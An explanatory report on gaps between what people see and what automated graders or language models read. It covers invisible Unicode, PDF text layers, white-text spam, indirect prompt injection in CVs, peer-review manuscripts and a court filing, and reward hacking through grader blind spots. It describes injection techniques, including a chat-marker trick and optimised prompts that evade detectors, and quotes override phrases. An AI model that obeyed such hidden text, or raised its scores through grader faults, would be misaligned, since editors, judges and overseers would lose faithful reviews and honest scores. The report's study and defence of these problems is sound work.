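# When Automated Graders and People See Different Versions of the Same Output

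## How a person and a grader come to see different things

An automated grader is a program that scores an output, such as a language model's answer, a computer program, a picture, a web page, or a document submitted to a journal or an employer. Organisations use graders when there is more to judge than people can read, most of all in testing and training language models, and treat the score as a stand-in for a careful reader's judgment. That only makes sense if the grader and the reader are given the same content, and quite often they aren't. The reader looks at a screen, while the grader receives whatever an earlier conversion step could extract from the file.

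Automated graders work in different ways. A matching script compares the output with a stored correct answer, either character by character or after minor cleanup of the text. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score an output or pick the better of two. A reward model returns a single number that predicts how much people would like the output. Its developers collect people's choices between pairs of outputs and adjust the model until it tends to give the chosen output the higher number.

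### Two paths out of one file

An output is stored as a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. To show it to a person, software first turns the bytes into characters. Nearly all modern software follows the Unicode standard, which gives every character a number, called its code point, whether or not the character is visible. An encoding such as UTF-8 defines how to write that number as one to four bytes. The software then renders the text: it picks a shape for each character, applies colours, sizes and positions, and draws the picture that the person reads. Much of what a file contains, such as a web page's style rules, is deliberately left out of that picture.

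The grader's path starts from the same bytes and usually skips the drawing. An extraction program collects the text, another step may cut it to a maximum length, and a tokenizer chops the remainder into tokens, units that are often only part of a word. A language model learns by predicting the next token from the tokens before it, as *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) describes the training. A language-model judge works by the same mechanism: the instructions and the output go in as one long run of tokens, and the verdict comes out as the tokens that follow. (A matching script needs no tokens and compares the characters directly.)

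A person and a grader can differ even in which characters they see. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a blog post from October 2024, links to a text file that a browser displays as a left bracket and a right bracket with nothing in between. A script that prints code points lists twelve more characters between the brackets. They come from a block of Unicode that mirrors the ordinary alphabet and that software, by convention, does not display. Some people who opened the file saw a string of accented letters and boxes instead. One commenter worked out that their software had guessed an older encoding and so had turned the same bytes into different characters. What a person sees therefore depends on their software, and it is safest to take it to mean the text as normally displayed on ordinary settings.

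PDF files can also contain a text layer, which is machine-readable text stored along with the visible page. Usually the layer is there because someone scanned a paper document and ran optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image, and the file kept both the image and the text. ABBYY's *The difference between the "Text over the page image" …*, a help page from a maker of OCR software, describes a setting that saves each page as an image and puts the recognised text underneath, so that people can search and copy it. A person reads the image, while an extraction program reads the text layer. Nothing in the format makes the two match, and ABBYY's *PDF Processing Mode* warns that text layers from some old scanning systems contain so many recognition errors that it is better to ignore them and run OCR on the page image again. Even when nobody intends to mislead, if OCR misreads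 an 8 as a 3 on an invoice, a grader that uses the text layer gets the wrong amount.

Different graders can receive different text from the same PDF. In *PhantomLint*, a paper about a tool for finding hidden instructions in documents, Murray (2025) notes that pdftotext, a common extraction program, skips text in a part of a PDF whose display is switched off, but ChatGPT still receives that text. So a person who checks a file with one extractor may not learn much about what a different grader will receive.

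For web pages, the choice of extractor is even more explicit. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web developers, describes two standard ways to get a page's text from a browser. One returns the text of every element, including scripts, style rules and anything hidden. The other uses the page's styling to leave out hidden elements. This requires the browser to update the page's layout, which can take a lot of computation, according to MDN. Anyone building a grader for a million pages therefore has a reason to choose the first method, even though it includes text that visitors don't see.

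Even the careful extraction method returns only words. If a banner covers the main paragraph of a page so that nobody can read it, the extractor still returns the same text as it would without the banner. Length limits also lose information. A grader may accept only a fixed number of tokens, in which case it never receives the end of a long report, which a person can reach by scrolling.

### A notation for the two views

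Some shorthand helps to keep these cases apart. It is this report's own and not standard in the field. For an output D:

- h(D) is the human view, what a person sees when software displays D in the ordinary way.
- g(D) is the grader view, the exact input that the grader receives after extraction, conversion and cutting.
- s(g(D)) is the score.

The score depends only on the grader view, g(D). Hidden text is text in the grader view that is absent from the human view. With hidden text, two outputs D and D′ have the same human view, h(D) = h(D′), but different grader views, g(D) ≠ g(D′). Typically, D′ is D plus a sentence that no reader can see. In grader blindness, the grader views are the same, g(D) = g(D′), but the human views differ, h(D) ≠ h(D′), as with the page under the banner and the page without the banner.

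Hidden text and grader blindness affect scores differently. With hidden text, the scores of D and D′ can differ, but a sufficiently robust judge might give the same score with or without the extra sentence. With grader blindness, the scores must be equal because the same input goes into the same scoring function. (If the judge is partly random, the scores come from the same distribution, which is no better.) A much more capable judge wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't receive the information that distinguishes the two outputs. Only a change to g can help, such as giving the grader a picture of the page.

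Sometimes the views match and the judgements still differ. Here, "match" means that both views contain the same content, even though h(D) is a picture and g(D) is usually a string of characters. A judge may still prefer the longer of two answers where a person finds it padded, and better extraction or rendering won't remove that difference. In all these situations the score strikes people as wrong, so it is worth comparing h(D) with g(D) before blaming the judge.

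A single output can also have several of these problems at once. If a scanned contract has a bad text layer, for example, the grader reads words that are not on the page and misses some that are there.

### The word "Paris", with something after it

The smallest example is a one-word answer. The test question is "What is the capital of France?", and the stored answer is "Paris". The model outputs "Paris" followed by a zero-width space (U+200B), a legitimate character that marks where a line may break without showing a gap. It is useful in scripts such as Thai that do not put spaces between words, and people can easily pick it up when they copy text from a web page.

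A person sees five letters, but the string has six code points because it also contains a zero-width space. In UTF-8, each letter takes one byte and the zero-width space takes three (e2 80 8b, according to UnicodeFYI's comparison page *ZERO WIDTH SPACE vs ZERO WIDTH NO-BREAK SPACE*), so the string is eight bytes long. The stored answer is only five bytes long, so an exact-match script finds the two unequal and marks a correct answer wrong.

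| | Human view | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 | Exact match with "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | five letters | 5 | 5 | yes |
| "Paris" and a zero-width space | five letters | 6 | 8 | no |

A programmer who has seen this problem before will trim white space from both ends of the answer before comparing. Many graders are written in Python, whose standard trimming function does not remove zero-width spaces. Mankoff (2011) reported this to Python's maintainers as a bug in *string.strip Does Not Remove Zero-Width-Space (ZWSP)*, after a third party sent him a string made up entirely of these characters. The maintainers closed the report as "not a bug" because Python follows Unicode, which does not class the zero-width space as white space. Mankoff wrote to the Unicode committee and learned that the character had counted as white space until version 4.0.1 of the standard.

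One of the maintainers, Martin v. Löwis, added that people usually trim text to display it, and that a leftover zero-width character does no harm there. He was right about h(D), but in g(D) the leftover character makes the difference between full marks and none. Another maintainer pointed out that programmers can specify extra characters to remove, which works for a grader as long as its author thought of the right characters in advance.

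Someone who submits "Paris" with invisible characters at the end gains nothing by it, but the example has the same structure as hidden text. The extra characters change what the grader sees (g) and the score, while what a person sees (h) stays the same.

### How a score trains a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces, so a grading error that would lose somebody a mark on a test can change the model.

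The model being trained is called the policy. In a common arrangement, the policy produces several outputs for a task, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make outputs like those with above-average scores more probable and outputs like those with below-average scores less probable. This repeats with new batches of tasks for perhaps thousands of rounds. The procedure pushes up the average of s(g(D)) over the outputs D that the policy produces. The human view h(D) is not in that expression, so it affects training only to the extent that g and s happen to track it.

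Suppose a policy is learning to write web pages for customers, and a grader reads the extracted text and awards points for each of the customer's wishes that the text mentions. In one page out of a thousand, the policy makes a styling mistake that puts a complete list of the wishes in a panel that never opens. Visitors can't see the list, but the extracted text includes it, so the page scores well. If the odds of this mistake start at 1 to 999 and each update multiplies them by 1.1, the mistake appears in about half of all pages after 73 updates, because 1.1 to the power of 73 is slightly more than 999. Real training is much less regular than this, but the odds do compound, and neither the developers nor the policy in this example set out to deceive anybody.

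People call it reward hacking when a model raises its score through a fault in the scoring without doing the task better. Selection on the score is enough to produce this, even without the intent that the word "hacking" implies. A model that can reason about how its grader works might start doing it sooner.

Selection can't reinforce the slip if the policy never produces it, because it never earns a score. Rare gaps can therefore stay undiscovered, although a long training run, with millions of outputs, is a fairly thorough search.

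The harm from grader blindness is harder to notice. A grader that receives only the text of a chart's labels will give equal scores to two charts that differ only in whether the labels overlap, so training does not favor the readable one. If readable charts are harder to produce, the policy may well drift toward unreadable ones while its average score stays the same.

A reward model trained on people's choices may still receive the answers in a different form from the one those people saw. They may have looked at neatly formatted answers, while the model receives the raw characters, including formatting marks. In that case, its training labels come from h and its inputs from g.

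### White text, from search engines to language models

People exploited the difference between the two views long before anyone trained language models with automated graders. The grader then was a search engine. Early engines ranked pages partly by how often the search terms occurred in them, which rewarded repetition. Since a page that repeats "maui golf real estate" dozens of times is annoying to read, some site owners set the repeated words in the colour of the background. *Spam*, a chapter of an online textbook from the Stanford NLP Group, explains that visitors could not see these words, but the indexing program still read them from the page's code.

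*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) illustrates the scoring with a calculation. A page's score for a term is the term's share of the words on the page, multiplied by a factor for how rare the term is across the whole collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its share is 0.2. If 4 out of 40 documents contain the word, the rarity factor is 10, and the score is 2. Adding "apple" thirty more times in the background colour raises its share to 36 out of 60, or 0.6, and triples the score to 6, but the page looks the same to a person.

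Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina distinguish boosting from hiding. The repetition boosts the page's ranking, while the colour serves only to hide the repetition from visitors and the search company's own editors. In the notation above, the spammer boosts by changing g and hides by holding h fixed.

When search engines learned to filter out repetition, spammers moved on to cloaking. A web server would check whether a request came from a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, or from a person's browser, and send a different page to each. This meant that h and g now came from different files. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggested that the crawler could identify itself as an ordinary browser. They estimated that 10 to 15% of web content was spam, based on three samples that ranged from 6.9% to 18%. That estimate covers all kinds of spam, and they had no figures for how much of it used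 hiding.

Google's spam policies still list white text on a white background as abuse. They expressly allow text that only screen readers pick up, if it is there to help the people who use them, and tabs and folding panels that show their contents on a click. The policy depends on whether the hidden text is there solely to manipulate the ranking. This seems sensible, because differences between what a page contains and what it displays are common on the web.

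Language models gave hidden text a new use. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl put a note on his web page, in white text on a white background, asking Microsoft's Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. According to Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024), Bing's chatbot soon described him as one, at least for a while. Murray dates the episode to March 2023 and knows of no earlier demonstration of hidden text aimed at a language model. At about the same time, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the user's open page. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. They showed that this can happen but did not estimate how often.

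A hidden keyword could only push a page up in the results, but Riedl's note worked as a request. Placing text in material that a model reads so that the model takes it for an instruction is called prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues called it *indirect* when the text arrives through a web page or document rather than from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The system's request and the candidate's sentence reach the model in the same prompt, and the model has no built-in boundary between them because it only predicts the next token from the sequence of tokens it receives.

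David C contrasts this with an older attack on databases, in which an attacker types a command into a form field. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. For language models, developers can mark the untrusted text as data or train the model to prioritize the real instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but David C thinks they may never stop them altogether.

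It is hard to say how common this is. Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for typical prompt injection phrases. An early, naive search mostly turned up articles about prompt injection, which showed the phrases in visible text. After a language model and then human reviewers sorted the candidates, most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to steer or deter AI systems, and self-promotion. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number and the archive leaves out most social media.

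Someone who writes a web page can seldom know whether a language model will read it, let alone what would happen if one did. A job applicant or a researcher submitting a paper has a much better idea of what is at stake. According to Murray, news reports of applicants putting white text in their CVs appeared before the end of 2023. Hidden instructions to reviewers later turned up in research manuscripts.

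## Hidden instructions in research papers

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it asks a few researchers in the same field to assess the manuscript and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Reviewing a paper takes hours, so some reviewers now upload the PDF and use a chatbot to evaluate it. An author who suspects this has a reason to include text in the paper that only the chatbot will read.

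### Eighteen manuscripts

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, contained instructions to language models in white or microscopic type. They came from research teams in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States, among others, and were mostly about computer science, according to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the site for typical phrases and found one more. The 18 hidden prompts fall into four types:

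| Type | Manuscripts | What the hidden text tells the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Write only a positive review, in some cases without any negatives |
| Accept paper | 3 | Recommend acceptance for the paper's contributions, rigour and novelty |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Follow a ready-made plan for the whole review |

The detailed outline is the cleverest of these prompts because a review that follows it looks balanced. It lists four strengths to praise and four trivial weaknesses to concede, such as the formatting of figures. Most of the other prompts are blunt. Seven manuscripts contain exactly the same two sentences, so Lin suspects that authors copied them from one another.

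Eighteen is a minimum, because authors can put the hidden text in the copy that reviewers get and delete it before they post the paper, and outsiders can't search a conference's submission system. Lin also searched four other preprint sites, and Google Scholar for published articles, and found no other cases.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the instruction as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI, which many journals and conferences forbid. Lin doesn't accept this defense. An instruction to review a completely different paper would expose the use of AI without helping the author, whereas all 18 prompts asked for something that would help. A glowing review is also poor evidence that a reviewer used AI, since people write those too. Lin still avoids accusing anyone of deliberate fraud and calls the prompts a "questionable research practice", a category for conduct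 that falls short of fabricating data or plagiarism.

### The retracted article

In October 2026, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal, published an article containing a hidden prompt by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China. Jones (2026) reports in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* that the text included the phrase "avoid mentioning any negative aspects". Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn. On 19 November the publisher confirmed that it had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

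The authors told the publisher that they had added the prompt to a revised manuscript, in white one-point type inside the statement on where to find the study's data. This detail comes from Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), which summarises reporting by the website Retraction Watch. A revised manuscript normally goes back to the reviewers after their first reports, so a prompt there would be useful to the authors. Nobody removed it before publication, and Arsel blamed publishers for leaving the final copyediting to machines. It is unknown whether any reviewer gave the manuscript to a language model.

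In another case, Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for misconduct in research papers, found an instruction to write a "balanced but ultimately good review" in a figure of a preprint on the site SSRN. The letters were tiny and exactly the same colour as the graph behind them, so a program that searches for white letters would have missed them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) quotes Brown as saying that the text box is missing from the published article.

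### Whether the prompts change a score

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested one of the prompts from arXiv, an order to write a positive review and leave out the negatives. They used two papers rejected by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They uploaded each paper to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) five times and asked for strengths, weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 10, then added the prompt in white text and repeated the test. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and every review still listed weaknesses.

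GPT-4o had already rated two rejected papers 8 or higher without the hidden prompt, so the prompt could not raise their ratings much. Collu and colleagues later tested five prompts from Lin's audit on the same two papers, using four wordings of the review request and ten repetitions, and again measured no effect.

They had much more success with prompts of their own, which left out the order to ignore earlier instructions because it openly contradicts the reviewer. One version phrased the hidden text as a preference of the person asking for the review. They put a marker that chat software uses to open the user's turn before the text, so that the model would take it as part of the reviewer's request instead of part of the paper. On 26 rejected papers, this version raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.93 to 9.79. A second version, which cast the model as a reviewer who wants to accept the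 paper, raised it to 9.01.

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test. They randomly selected 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, both accepted and rejected, and hid one prompt of each of Lin's types in them, copied word for word from the real manuscripts. They call these fixed prompts static. Five models reviewed every paper three times using ICLR's criteria. In a second experiment, a language model read the review that a prompt had produced, rewrote the prompt to get a more favorable review, and repeated this for up to three rounds.

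The table shows average ratings on a ten-point scale. The rows with 2 or 26 papers come from Collu and colleagues, and the rows with 100 papers come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Reviewing model | Papers | No hidden text | Prompts from real manuscripts | Prompts the researchers wrote or optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 8.3 and 8.0 (one per paper) | 8.7 and 8.0 (one per paper) | – |
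| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | – | 9.01 and 9.79 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | – | 8.22 and 9.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | – | 7.78 and 8.19 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 5.73 | 5.78 to 6.97 | 6.76 and 6.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 7.03 | 6.92 to 8.94 | 9.75 and 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 100 | 7.06 | 7.73 to 9.86 | 9.94 and 10.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 6.38 | 7.17 to 7.84 | 8.55 and 8.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 6.07 | 6.96 to 9.61 | 9.73 and 9.95 |

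The ratings for optimised prompts are somewhat too high because Zhou and colleagues recorded the best rating from any round. A model's ratings vary slightly when it reviews the same paper several times, so the highest of several ratings is usually above a single rating, even if rewriting the prompt has no effect. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-Chat, whose ratings were near 10 from the start, but it could account for some of GPT-5's modest gain.

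### Why the results differ

Starting scores limit how far ratings can rise, but they explain little else about the difference. A paper at 8.3 can gain at most 1.7 points, while GPT-5's average of 5.73 leaves room for more than four. Yet GPT-5, which started lowest, gained the least from the optimised prompts, and GPT-4o's ratings rose from 7.93 to 9.79 once the wording changed.

Wording and model matter more, and the effect of each depends on the other. The plain order to ignore all instructions and write a positive review, which appears in seven of Lin's manuscripts, changed scores by −0.11 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.05 with GPT-5, so its failure with GPT-4o was not unusual. The same order raised scores by 2.38 points with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The combined prompt raised scores by 2.80 points with DeepSeek-Chat and 1.91 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only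 0.20 with GPT-5.

GPT-5's result is odd because half of the combined prompt, the request to recommend acceptance, worked better on its own, gaining 0.82 points. Zhou and colleagues think that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to resist phrases like "ignore all previous instructions", so the opening words made the rest of the prompt less effective. The detailed outline, which has no such phrase and resembles ordinary reviewing guidelines, gained 1.24 points, the most of any static prompt with GPT-5. The numbers fit this explanation, although nobody outside OpenAI can check it against the training data.

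The chat marker probably helped Collu and colleagues' prompts succeed. They tested its effect with a different hidden instruction, which told GPT-4o to use look-alike Cyrillic letters in its review. With the marker, the instruction worked in 90% of reviews for one paper and 95% for the other, compared with 0% and 5% without it. The researchers did not repeat the comparison for the prompts that ask for a high rating.

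The studies also differed in how the models received the PDF. Zhou and colleagues first ran every paper through a text extractor, which kept the white text. They note that a system that shows the model images of the pages would not pass that text on. Collu and colleagues used the upload button of commercial chatbots, as a hurried reviewer would, and the companies' extraction methods are not public. GPT-4o did receive the hidden text, though, since it answered yes when they asked whether there was a hidden instruction at the end of the conclusions. In the notation of the previous section, the hidden prompt changed g(D) but hardly changed the score.

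Whether a hidden prompt works can also depend on what the reviewer asks for. In Lin's own trials, hidden prompts made no difference when the request explicitly called for critical comments. Two papers are also too few to show much about how a prompt would work on other papers, even with many repetitions.

Tomorrow's Publisher also summarises an experiment from the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, in which three AI systems reviewed simulated papers. Under some conditions, hidden prompts raised acceptance recommendations from none to nearly all, and the systems also found fewer scientific flaws. The missed flaws may be the worse effect, because an editor can discount a suspiciously high rating more easily than notice a missing objection.

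### Asking the reviewer model to look for tampering

Zhou and colleagues also tried to defend a reviewer model, DeepSeek-Chat, against the optimised prompts by telling it to look for manipulative instructions before scoring each paper. It found them in 99 of 100 papers, and the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 for clean papers. Individual ratings recovered less well. Twenty-five papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their own clean rating, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it, as if the model were penalising them.

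It worked better to have a separate detector search the text for hidden prompts and remove those it found before the reviewer model read the paper. With its best wording, the detector caught 97% of the prompts, three papers kept an inflated rating, and none lost more than 1.5 points. Removing the text seems better than asking a judge to ignore it.

Then Zhou and colleagues had a language model write a new prompt for each paper to evade the defence. The reviewer that checked for hidden prompts and scored the paper in one step now caught only 24 of 100 prompts, and 30 papers gained more than 1.5 points. Searching for suspicious words is no safer. When Collu and colleagues disguised those words in their Cyrillic-letter prompt, it still worked in 79% of reviews, down from 93%.

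These defences all try to recognise manipulation from the wording of the text. Tools like Murray's PhantomLint instead compare the extracted text with the visible page, so they don't depend on predicting how a hidden instruction will be worded.

### How often a language model reads the paper

A hidden prompt does nothing unless a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. The best figures on this come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run with the organisers of ICML 2026. This machine-learning conference had 24,661 submissions, 17,886 reviewers and two policies on language models. The conservative policy banned any use of them in reviewing. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and to polish their own sentences, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

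The experiment randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy. For example, it moved 1,686 papers whose authors would have accepted either policy to the conservative one and compared them with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, with average ratings of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. The experiment compared two policies, and reviewers broke both, so these similar results don't show that it makes no difference whether reviewers use language models.

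In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one prohibited use. These figures come from 1,486 volunteers, not from the randomised comparison. The true share of rule-breakers could well be higher, since people may not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously, and the survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught.

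However, 22.5% isn't the share of reviewers whom a hidden prompt could reach, because someone who asks a chatbot to smooth a paragraph of a review has also "used a language model", and a prompt hidden in the PDF can't affect that. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that tries to recognise AI-written text. It classified only 52.2% of reviews of papers under the conservative policy as human-written, and 37.0% under the permissive one. This doesn't settle how many reviewers uploaded the paper either, because such programs often mistake human text that a model has polished for machine writing.

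### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

ICML's organisers counted some of these uploads by hiding text in the submissions. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a person, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer would hardly ever write both by accident. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, the organisers put the probability of even one false match at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked each match, because a reviewer might have noticed the instruction and quoted it.

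ICML found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had used them in 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own, and ICML rejected those 497 papers.

The 795 reviews are 1.5% of those written under the conservative policy. Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, where the organisers took no action. Both are minimum figures. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in trials before the deadline, but the phrases appear in a review only if the reviewer pastes in the model's text with little editing. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless reviewers.

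This is also the strongest evidence that hidden text in a PDF changes real reviews, because the experiments above were all simulations. A hidden prompt for a high rating might not have worked as well, because praising a bad paper conflicts with what the reviewer asked for in a way that including a harmless phrase doesn't.

The arXiv authors could have used a trap like ICML's if they had only wanted to expose AI use. Its phrases are unrelated to the paper's quality, and each paper's pair of phrases can be checked afterwards.

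NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. It forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots because that breaches confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word file, as he sometimes does when reviewing. He assumed that the authors had put it there and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding a hidden prompt in a second submission. When reviewers asked, the organisers told them not to penalise individual papers, but a reviewer who never asks may still do so. Auer also objects that the conference is treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers who were tired of reviews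 pasted from chatbots.

### Manipulation without hidden text

Even if journals removed all hidden text before anybody read a paper, authors could still write visible text that appeals to a language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested this by changing only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions, and a reviewer model rated the paper six times with each. The best version became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. Writing a fresh abstract from a summary of the paper worked better than rewording the abstract with its exact meaning kept or exaggerating its claims. The procedure took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

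With the best of the three methods, the rating rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers. Among those papers, the average increase on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini.

These numbers cover only 38% of the papers. If scores for the other 62% had not changed, the average gain over all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The combined hidden prompt raised scores by an average of 1.91 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro over all 100 papers, and it needed no optimisation. The comparison is rough because the models and papers differ, but it suggests that removing hidden text would eliminate the larger, easier gain and leave a smaller one in place.

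When an abstract is rewritten, people still see the same text that the model receives, so comparing the two views would not reveal the change. The rewriting may not be improper, since authors are supposed to improve their abstracts. Exaggeration is improper, but a human reviewer can at least see it and object.

The effect also varies a lot from model to model. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-5.5 rewrote papers that had received a low rating. When it strengthened the way a paper presented its evidence, the average rating rose from 3.00 to 5.09 with a Gemini 3.5 reviewer but only to 3.14 with Sonnet 5. Some of the rise is probably chance, because papers picked for a low first rating tend to score higher when rated again. Rewrites that weakened the presentation also raised the average with Gemini 3.5, from 3.00 to 4.00.

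Ordinary phrasing may have a similar influence on a model's scores even when the author doesn't intend it. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked at 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to the 2021 national research assessment. In all four main subject groups, ChatGPT gave higher average scores to abstracts that used any of 282 three-word phrases claiming novelty. But research that claims to be novel may often be more novel, and Kousha and Thelwall don't conclude that the phrases caused the higher scores.

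### What journals and conferences forbid

Rules for reviewers differ widely. In July 2025, according to Lin, the publisher Elsevier banned AI from peer review entirely, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% permitted some uses and 22% gave no guidance. ICLR lets authors and reviewers use language models for its 2026 conference, but they must disclose it and take responsibility for whatever the model writes. The AI conference AAAI has gone furthest toward using AI in review. Since its 2026 edition, it has given every paper an AI-written review without a score alongside the human reviews, so authors know that a language model will read their paper.

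The retraction shows that Taylor & Francis treats a hidden prompt as a breach of its policies even after publication. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* explicitly forbids all prompt injection by authors, and the conference may reject every submission by an author whose paper contains it, whether or not all the co-authors knew. ICML also keeps the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask.

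The rule defines prompt injection as inserting specially crafted text to manipulate language models, and it doesn't require the text to be hidden. Read literally, it would also cover an abstract that an author had tuned against a reviewer model, although it is hard to see how ICML could prove the author had done this.

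## Hidden text in court filings, job applications and a school quiz

In August 2026 a judge in Connecticut sanctioned a man for hiding instructions to AI systems in his court filings. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. The court's chief clerk had refused his request for a default, a ruling against a defendant who fails to respond as the rules require. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), a legal alert from Harris Beach Murtha, reports that on 24 July he then filed a new motion with white text below the heading and again at the end. The text instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and to help reverse the clerk's decision. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

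Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text because he was reading the case on paper, and these two filings had more white space than Elliott's others. The letters were in three-point type, as Koebler reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026), but they still took up room on the page, leaving gaps that a model given only the extracted text would not have seen.

On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing and warned him about concealed text. Elliott's next filing contained hidden nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, 4 August, he filed two more documents, one with the hidden message "hi :) i hope yo ucant see me" and one with a hidden link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video.

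At the hearing, Elliott said he had been auditing the court. Some earlier orders had consisted only of the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said the later messages were a joke. Spader did not believe the audit story. Elliott later wrote to Koebler that the instruction could have had only two outcomes. Either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI system would encounter it, which would confirm that the court used AI. The court used no AI on his filings but found the text anyway. Elliott also left out the possibility that an AI system would follow the instruction without anyone noticing.

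*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. Spader held that the attempt was itself wrong, although the hidden text had not affected any decision. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule that makes people verify what AI tools produce for them, but it doesn't cover text planted to influence somebody else's tool, so Spader relied on the duty of candour and the court's authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one party contacts the judge without the other's knowledge. He wrote that Elliott could have addressed the court's software in visible words, and that hiding them was itself evidence of a malicious purpose. Spader found no American precedent but cited a case from Brazil. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026),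 a labour court there had fined lawyers for the same thing earlier that year.

Elliott lost his permission to file electronically. He must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, but his case continues. Spader called this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct". It also works technically, because white text leaves no mark on white paper and so won't appear in a scan. Harris Beach Murtha's alert is therefore mistaken in suggesting that OCR picks up letters of any colour.

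### Schlegel's argument

Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, report that Scott Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, had described this risk in November 2025. Courts were starting to use language models to summarise filings and check that they follow the rules. Schlegel, in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, points out that such a tool reads a PDF's text layer while the judge looks at the page. If the tool also follows instructions in that layer, it may not be able to tell the court's own standing order from a sentence planted by one of the parties. The judge might then get a slanted summary, or the software might approve a defective filing or move a case up the queue.

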